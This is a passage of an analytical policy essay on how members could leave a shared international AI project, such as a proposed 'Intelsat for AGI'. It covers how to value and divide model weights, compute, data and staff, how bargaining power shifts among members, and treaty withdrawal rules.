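An Intelsat member could leave on three months' notice. It lost its votes as soon as the notice arrived, so it could not influence decisions whose results it would not have to live with. But it normally still owed its share of any spending approved before the notice arrived.

In return, Intelsat paid the member for its share of the assets at book value, meaning their original cost minus depreciation and debts. Suppose the satellites had cost 500 and depreciated by 300, and Intelsat owed 50. The book value would be 150, and a member with a 10% share would receive 15. If Intelsat had already ordered new satellites for 100, the member would also owe 10. The member's share of the book value would still be 15 even if a buyer would have paid 400 for the whole system.

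Book value is harder to dispute than an expert's estimate, but it pays a departing member nothing for the organisation's prospects. Intelsat could also spread the payment over the period in which other members recovered their capital, so that a departure did not leave it short of cash.

### When both sides can keep a copy

Partnership-dissolution theory usually assumes that one partner must end up with the asset, but every member of a joint AI project can keep a complete copy of the model weights. Applying exit rules from satellites and nuclear power to model weights is an inference.

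Suppose a model is worth 100 to A or B if only one of them has it, but 30 to each if both have it, because they would compete for the same customers. Giving each a copy then reduces the total value from 100 to 60.

| What happens to the weights | A ends up with | B ends up with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep a copy | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A keeps the only copy and pays B 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A pays B 50, but B secretly keeps a copy | −20 | 80 | 60 |

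Both would gain if B sold its rights and deleted its copy, but A has to believe that B has deleted it. If A thinks B will cheat with probability *q*, the most it will pay is 70 × (1 − q), so it will pay 50 only if *q* is below about 29%. An honest B would want at least 30, the value of the copy it gives up, so no deal is possible once *q* exceeds about 57%. Both partners then keep a copy and lose the joint gain of 40, even if B would have kept its word.

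If two governments want a model for their own hospitals and schools, it may be worth just as much to each when the other has it too, and deleting a copy would then be a waste. But extra copies give thieves more targets, and a government that wanted the model for a military advantage could lose most of that advantage if its former partner kept a copy. The partners should therefore ask what each would use the model for before they decide who may keep it.

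A departing member could also keep the right to use the model through a service the others run. This avoids a second copy, but leaves the member in Britain's position, since the others could cut off its access.

Dividing encrypted weights among the members, as Forethought suggests, creates another problem when a member leaves. If nine founders each hold one part and running the model takes six, the project could lose three founders and still run it, but each of the remaining six could then block its use. If a fourth left with its part, nobody could use the model. The members would need to encrypt the weights again and issue new parts before a departure took effect.

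### Compute, data and people

Chips and buildings are easier to divide than weights because only one partner can have them at a time. But their price would depend partly on how fast chips age, which is disputed. Suppose a project bought chips for 600 two years ago. If it spreads the cost evenly over six years, the chips have a book value of 400, and a member with a quarter of the project would receive 100. If it spreads the cost over three years, the member would receive 50. The members could agree on the schedule at the start or, like Siemens and Areva, appoint an independent expert at the end.

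Who keeps the hardware depends as much on where it is as on the contract. A host that leaves will still have the data centre on its territory, and the others may be unable to remove the chips without its permission. It may therefore make sense to agree that the host keeps the hardware and pays for it, unless the project can't run anywhere else.

A departing member can ask the others to return or delete the data it contributed. However, a model already trained on the data will retain some of what it learned, and removing this reliably might require retraining the model. If retraining would cost 50 and the data was worth only 5 to its owner, both sides would be better off if the remaining members paid the owner 10 instead. Payment would not work for medical records that a government had promised its citizens to protect, so the members would need to settle such cases before training begins.

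Engineers will take home what they have learned, as they did from China's car ventures. A ban on hiring can delay this, but a government is unlikely to promise not to use its own citizens' skills. The Commission's reasoning in the Siemens case suggests a ban should last only as long as the information is useful. For the details of a particular model, that might be much less than three years. Partners can treat methods and finished models separately, as Microsoft and OpenAI did by setting different end dates for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research and to its models.

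### Duties that should outlast membership

Promises that protect people outside the project should not end when a member leaves. A former member that keeps a copy of the weights might have to guard them against theft, leave the model's safeguards in place, and warn the others if the model behaves dangerously. The remaining members should give it the same warnings. Anyone who helped to test the model may also know how to make it do harmful things. The three-year limit in the Siemens case applied to confidentiality as well as competition, which made sense for commercial secrets but would be unsuitable for this kind of knowledge. The members could instead put safety duties in a separate agreement that lasts as long as anyone holds the weights.

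Rules on who keeps what would be difficult to enforce between states. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Business Court Grants Summary Judgment And Enforces "Texas Shootout" Buy-Sell Clause* (March 2026) reported a ruling that held two companies to a buy-sell clause, and Siemens and Areva obeyed their arbitrators' orders. Under Intelsat's treaty, by contrast, a new dispute with a state that had already left went to arbitration only if that state agreed.

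States can settle payments fairly reliably if the project holds the money. They can also divide the hardware if the member due to receive it already has it or can collect it. A treaty can grant rights to patents and published methods, but it cannot make engineers forget what they have learned. Members can rely on each other's promises to delete weights or data, or to keep a model secure, only to the extent that they can check whether those promises are kept.

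Paying a departing member in instalments, as Intelsat could, would give it a reason to keep such promises. In the example, B would gain 30 by secretly keeping a copy of the weights. If A withheld the whole payment of 50 until inspectors had finished their work, and B would lose it if caught, B could not expect to gain by cheating as long as the inspectors had at least a 60% chance of finding the copy. But a copy of the weights can fit on a few hard drives, so finding one in a country that wanted to hide it would be very hard.

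## What do the two bodies of research predict for a shared AI project?

Before joining a shared AI project, a government has to consider that it might later leave or be pushed out. Research on host governments and joint ventures can help it judge that risk. Applying this research to shared AI projects is an inference, except where a source makes the comparison itself.

### Who corresponds to whom?

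The state that hosts the data centres, staff and weights resembles the host government in Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Members that supply money or chips resemble the mining company, and a technically weaker member resembles the joint-venture partner that joined to learn from the other.

Writers on AI have made part of this comparison, with American companies as the investors. Marks likens Saudi Arabia to a landlord, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that conditions in the host country can make an American data centre abroad a security risk. In the American-led proposals for a shared project, the United States would instead be the host, and its allies would help pay for buildings there.

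The allies would be more exposed to a later change in terms than Vernon's mining companies were. A mine's host country needed years to learn how to run it, but the United States could run the data centres from the first day. An ally that had paid its share in advance would have little left to bargain with. A chip supplier would be safer, because the United States would keep wanting new chips.

It is less clear who would learn from the project. Under Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", the project would contract out development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The contractors' engineers would learn the most, and many of them would probably work in the United States. A government that joined to learn would need to get its own engineers onto the contractors' teams.

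A member can also have several roles at once. The Netherlands might contribute money, supply ASML's machines, host a data centre and send engineers to learn. It would lose the influence its money gave it once the project had spent the money, but the machines might become more important every year.

### What could a member fall back on?

A member that left could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. By this measure, leaving would set a member back about three months, or six if it refused to use Chinese models.

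This is probably too optimistic for a government that joined for its security. Companies may have better models they have not released. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 8–10 months on benchmarks with private data, compared with 4–6 months on public ones, so the estimated lag depends heavily on the test used.

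A model that is only a short time behind can also be much less capable. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American test of the model on 41 recent flaws in a browser engine. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best closed models did on about 20 of the 41. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them.

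A departing member also needs chips to run whatever it downloads. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no known major concentrations of operating AI chips. US law may also reach some of the chips in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, suggests that Washington could claim some authority over those with American operators, which account for roughly half of the total value.

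Building new frontier models would cost far more than running old ones. Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for some 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them.

How much the lag matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. If the best models doubled in some ability every year, a model 93 days behind would have about 84% of the leader's ability, but if they doubled every three months, it would have about half. Faster progress could therefore make a departing member's outside option much worse even if the lag stayed at three months.

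### If the leader pulls ahead

If the strongest member, probably the United States, increases its lead, Inkpen and Beamish's theory implies that it would ask for new terms, because it would need its partners less. It might want more of the compute on its own territory, or fewer decisions that require its partners' consent. It would have less reason to leave, since by staying it could keep receiving money and chips and share less in return.

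Access would probably change first, because a government can restrict it by order, while changing votes or ownership normally takes an agreement. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

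The government then allowed Anthropic to release the models to certain trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It ended the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

These allies were customers, not members of a joint project, and a treaty might have protected them better. But Leicht argues that the American government acted for domestic reasons, without seriously considering the effect on allies. If so, partners can lose access even when nobody is trying to pressure them. A similar order could bar a shared project's foreign engineers from their own laboratory. New rules about which nationalities may work on the best models would therefore be an early warning.

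The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an older precedent. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada handed over research and some of their scientists. The United States excluded both countries from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war, and they could not take back the knowledge they had already shared.

Most weaker members would probably stay in a project that treated them worse, because their alternatives would have worsened too. The member most likely to leave would be a supplier that could sell its next machines elsewhere. The leader might also remove a member whose contribution it could replace, as the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme.

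American progress could break up a project that excludes the United States. Leicht expects Washington to try to win over individual members, perhaps by offering Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. The member with the best offer would then be the most likely to leave, even if it had learned nothing from the others. Leicht proposes that members who leave early lose their initial contribution, which would make it a hostage in Williamson's sense. This would deter a member only while its contribution was worth more than the American offer.

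### If the followers catch up

If the weaker members catch up instead, they would be the ones asking for new terms. Intelsat's history suggests that they would want more votes and permission to start their own projects. They would probably also ask for more compute on their own territory. The leader might respond as companies do in a learning race, by withholding its newest methods from its partners.

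The follower with the best mix of engineers, chips and energy would be the most likely to leave, but it would probably need partners. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A country that spent three years learning would face a cost 8 to 43 times as large as when it started, so it might have caught up in skill and still be unable to afford its own project.

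Early signs would include engineers returning to national laboratories and members asking for permission to train larger models of their own. Another would be a shrinking lag for open-weight models, though this would reflect progress by companies outside the project rather than what its members had learned. In Raschka's data, major open-weight models were between 64 and 175 days behind at release, with no clear trend since 2024, which suggests that the followers have kept pace but not caught up.

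### If AI does the research

A third possibility is that AI takes over most of the work of improving AI. Members that had mainly contributed researchers, as Britain and Canada would in Belfield's plan, would then lose much of their bargaining power to those that controlled chips, electricity or the model weights. The members that gained power would then ask for new terms.

Learning races would matter less in this case. A partner normally needs years of shared work to absorb what another knows, but a member with a copy of the weights and enough chips could have the model do work that its own engineers had never mastered. The fraction of output that the host could produce alone, which is part of the condition for keeping a deal, would jump instead of rising slowly. The obsolescing bargain would therefore be a better guide than the joint-venture research, and the member most likely to break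 away would be a host that already had the chips.

Partners' engineers might notice the change first, because they would get less of the important work and less compute for their own experiments. Disputes would shift from staff to how much compute the AI researchers could use. People outside the project might notice nothing until a member left, because the most useful models would be in use inside the laboratory.

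Forethought's plan is partly designed for this possibility. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it. They would also have to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. This would keep the most valuable ability inside the project, which would make control of the project more valuable.

### Would the terms of an "Intelsat for AGI" last?

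Forethought expects many details of its plan to be wrong, so drafting flaws, such as those in some of the voting rules, matter less than problems that no redraft could fix.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. That is just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so it could choose the developer, release weights or amend the treaty alone. In Forethought's summary, these decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent the United States from acting alone, but the draft treaty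 omits that requirement.

Enforcement is harder to fix. It also counts as a major decision, so the United States could use its 52% to block any action against itself. The drafters could exclude a member from votes on its own conduct, but the others would still need some way to make it comply, so Forethought's kill switches and divided weights, discussed earlier as possible hostages, matter more than the voting rules.

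If half the compute is in the United States, the United States initially gains only slightly by keeping the deal. Suppose output is proportional to compute and the whole project produces 100 a year. The United States receives 52 by keeping the deal and 50 by breaking it and keeping only its own half of the compute. If better methods and a stockpile of chips later let it produce 80 alone, breaking the deal would gain it 28 a year. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, that gain is worth 280, so to deter it, its partners would have to threaten a loss of nearly three years of the whole project's output.

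The ban on training outside the project would hold back the followers more than the leader. They could not practise what they had learned, so their outside options would stay poor. This would make the project more stable, but it would also make it easier for the leader to impose worse terms on them. Members could buy frontier chips, and countries not in good standing would be cut off from trade in AI. A small country that left and trained its own model could therefore lose its customers and its access to chips. The United States would suffer less because it has large AI companies of its own. The ban would weaken over time if better methods let developers build stronger models below the limit, although the project could change the limit.

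The treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would agree on lasting terms within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Unlike the original Intelsat's members, they might by then face a United States whose lead had grown. They might also argue about whether AGI had arrived, as Microsoft and OpenAI might have done. Forethought would let an expert committee decide if necessary. The draft does not specify what happens if the members cannot agree on lasting terms. In that case, whoever benefited from the temporary terms would have a reason to delay.

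The table shows how each term might fare on the three paths.

| Term | The leader pulls ahead | The followers catch up | AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of equity and votes for the United States | Survives, but the United States may want more | The others demand a larger share | Members with chips and power demand more |
| Two-thirds rule for major decisions | The United States tries to narrow or ignore it | Survives, and the others want it to cover more | Survives only if members can see what the AI is doing |
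| Half the compute in the United States | The United States wants more than half | Other members want more on their own territory | Becomes the main dispute |
| Ban on frontier training elsewhere | Binds the others, while the United States may seek exceptions | The strongest followers want it lifted | Becomes more valuable and harder to check |
| Temporary treaty | The United States delays the talks or uses them to gain more | The followers want early talks | Members dispute whether AGI has arrived |

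Terms that rest on physical control look more durable than those that rest on votes, because after a quarrel the data centres would still be in several countries and a supplier could still refuse to deliver. The allies should therefore worry more about where the next data centre goes than about a few percentage points of equity. But a version of the project that protected them better might never start. Forethought deliberately limits the other members' influence because it thinks that giving them more would make the United States less willing to join and the project more bureaucratic.

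Belfield's allied partnership promises allies less. The United States would host all the main computing clusters, its security agencies would guard them, and it would have the final say. Allies could object or withdraw. The United States would have few promises to break, so the arrangement might look stable for longer. But if the United States pulled ahead, an ally's threat to withdraw would mean little unless that ally supplied something the United States could not replace. If the allies caught up, the same threat would become much more serious, and the United States would probably have to offer them votes or compute.

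Belfield proposes starting with a pilot project and then increasing investment gradually. This resembles Pitchford and Snyder's instalments and would limit how much an ally could lose at any one time. "Intelsat for AGI" also raises money in stages, but only from members that join after the founders.

### Leaving by the rules

Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause, so the rules for leaving would come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) applies to AI. A state can leave a treaty without such a clause if every other party consents, if the parties evidently meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. It can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee, so a shift in power that everyone expected when they signed would be a weak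 legal ground for leaving.

Finke studies agreements to limit AI training, where the problem of leaving is similar to that in a joint project. Finke recommends a five-year term that can be extended by two years, and would let a state leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so if a country outside the agreement began to build one, members would have time to withdraw and respond.

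A four-month notice period is also a little longer than the best open-weight model's lag of 93 days. If the lag stayed the same, a member that lost access to the project's models on the day it gave notice could, by the end of the period, download a model about as good as the project's best had been a month after the notice. It would still be behind, but it would not have lost ground permanently. The remaining members would worry that a departing member could copy a great deal in four months, so they might want its access to new weights to stop when it gives notice, as voting rights did in the original Intelsat.

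Withdrawal clauses have not prevented disputes. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after deciding it wanted the defences the treaty restricted. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty and accused the United States of breaking it. In these cases, the treaties' wording seems to have affected how other countries judged a departure more than whether it happened.

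Some proposed agreements to limit AI would lift the limits once the signatories had created a jointly monitored project. Finke points out that any country that had to take part in the project would have considerable influence over whether the limits stayed. It could then ask for a larger share of the project in return for joining, which would be hold-up before anyone had built anything.

### Where the comparison may fail

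AI may move too fast for the bargaining these theories describe. Intelsat's members took four years to replace their first agreement, while the American government cut off Anthropic's foreign users in a day. A member might learn that someone had changed the terms without first demanding a renegotiation.

Speed can make hold-up worse, however, because the other partners have less time to react. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own pace. If AI gets too far ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can temporarily hide its newest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The same should apply to partners that cannot see one another's internal AI models.

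Another objection is that the first project to build AGI might gain a permanent advantage, although Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also considers a future in which competitors soon catch up. Governments in Vernon's model could lose future investment, and companies in joint ventures could lose future partners, but a state with a permanent advantage might need neither.

The theories predict a bad outcome if members expect one of them to become permanently dominant, because a deal in Thomas and Worrall's model fails if the parties know which year will be its last. Members who expected this soon would have good reason to refuse to join or to insist on physical safeguards first. Their belief could make a project fail even if such dominance were impossible.

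No court has authority over states, which is a serious problem for applying the joint-venture research. It matters much less for the research on host governments, which already takes it into account. An alliance may not make up for the missing court. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models American pressure on Denmark over Greenland as a game among NATO members. Each member may want the others to resist the pressure while avoiding the burden itself, and the country most likely to break the alliance's rules is also the one the alliance most depends on to enforce them. An American-led AI project would have the same problem.

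Security motives are a better reason for doubt. The examples with A and B assume that money can make up for a smaller share, but a government may refuse a deal that would make it richer if the deal would strengthen a rival even more. This makes some break-ups more likely than the business research implies, as with the revolutionary governments that nationalised foreign companies. But security can also hold a project together, because allies that feared China might accept terms that no company would.

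Governments' aims also change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A state may sincerely promise restraint and then elect new leaders, or its leaders may become more ambitious as they come closer to dominance. Most of the models explained here let each side's strength change but hold its aims fixed. An ally that studied only the balance of power could therefore fail to anticipate a change in aims after an election.

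Finally, a shared AI project would have few members, and there might be only one such project. Researchers could estimate how often joint ventures end because they had hundreds or thousands to study. In a project with nine founders and one dominant member, a single leader's decision could matter more than any average. The predictions therefore describe the pressures on members better than they describe what any one member will do. Even exact models can leave this uncertainty. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same two firms could end up either racing or holding back when the risk of disaster is moderate.
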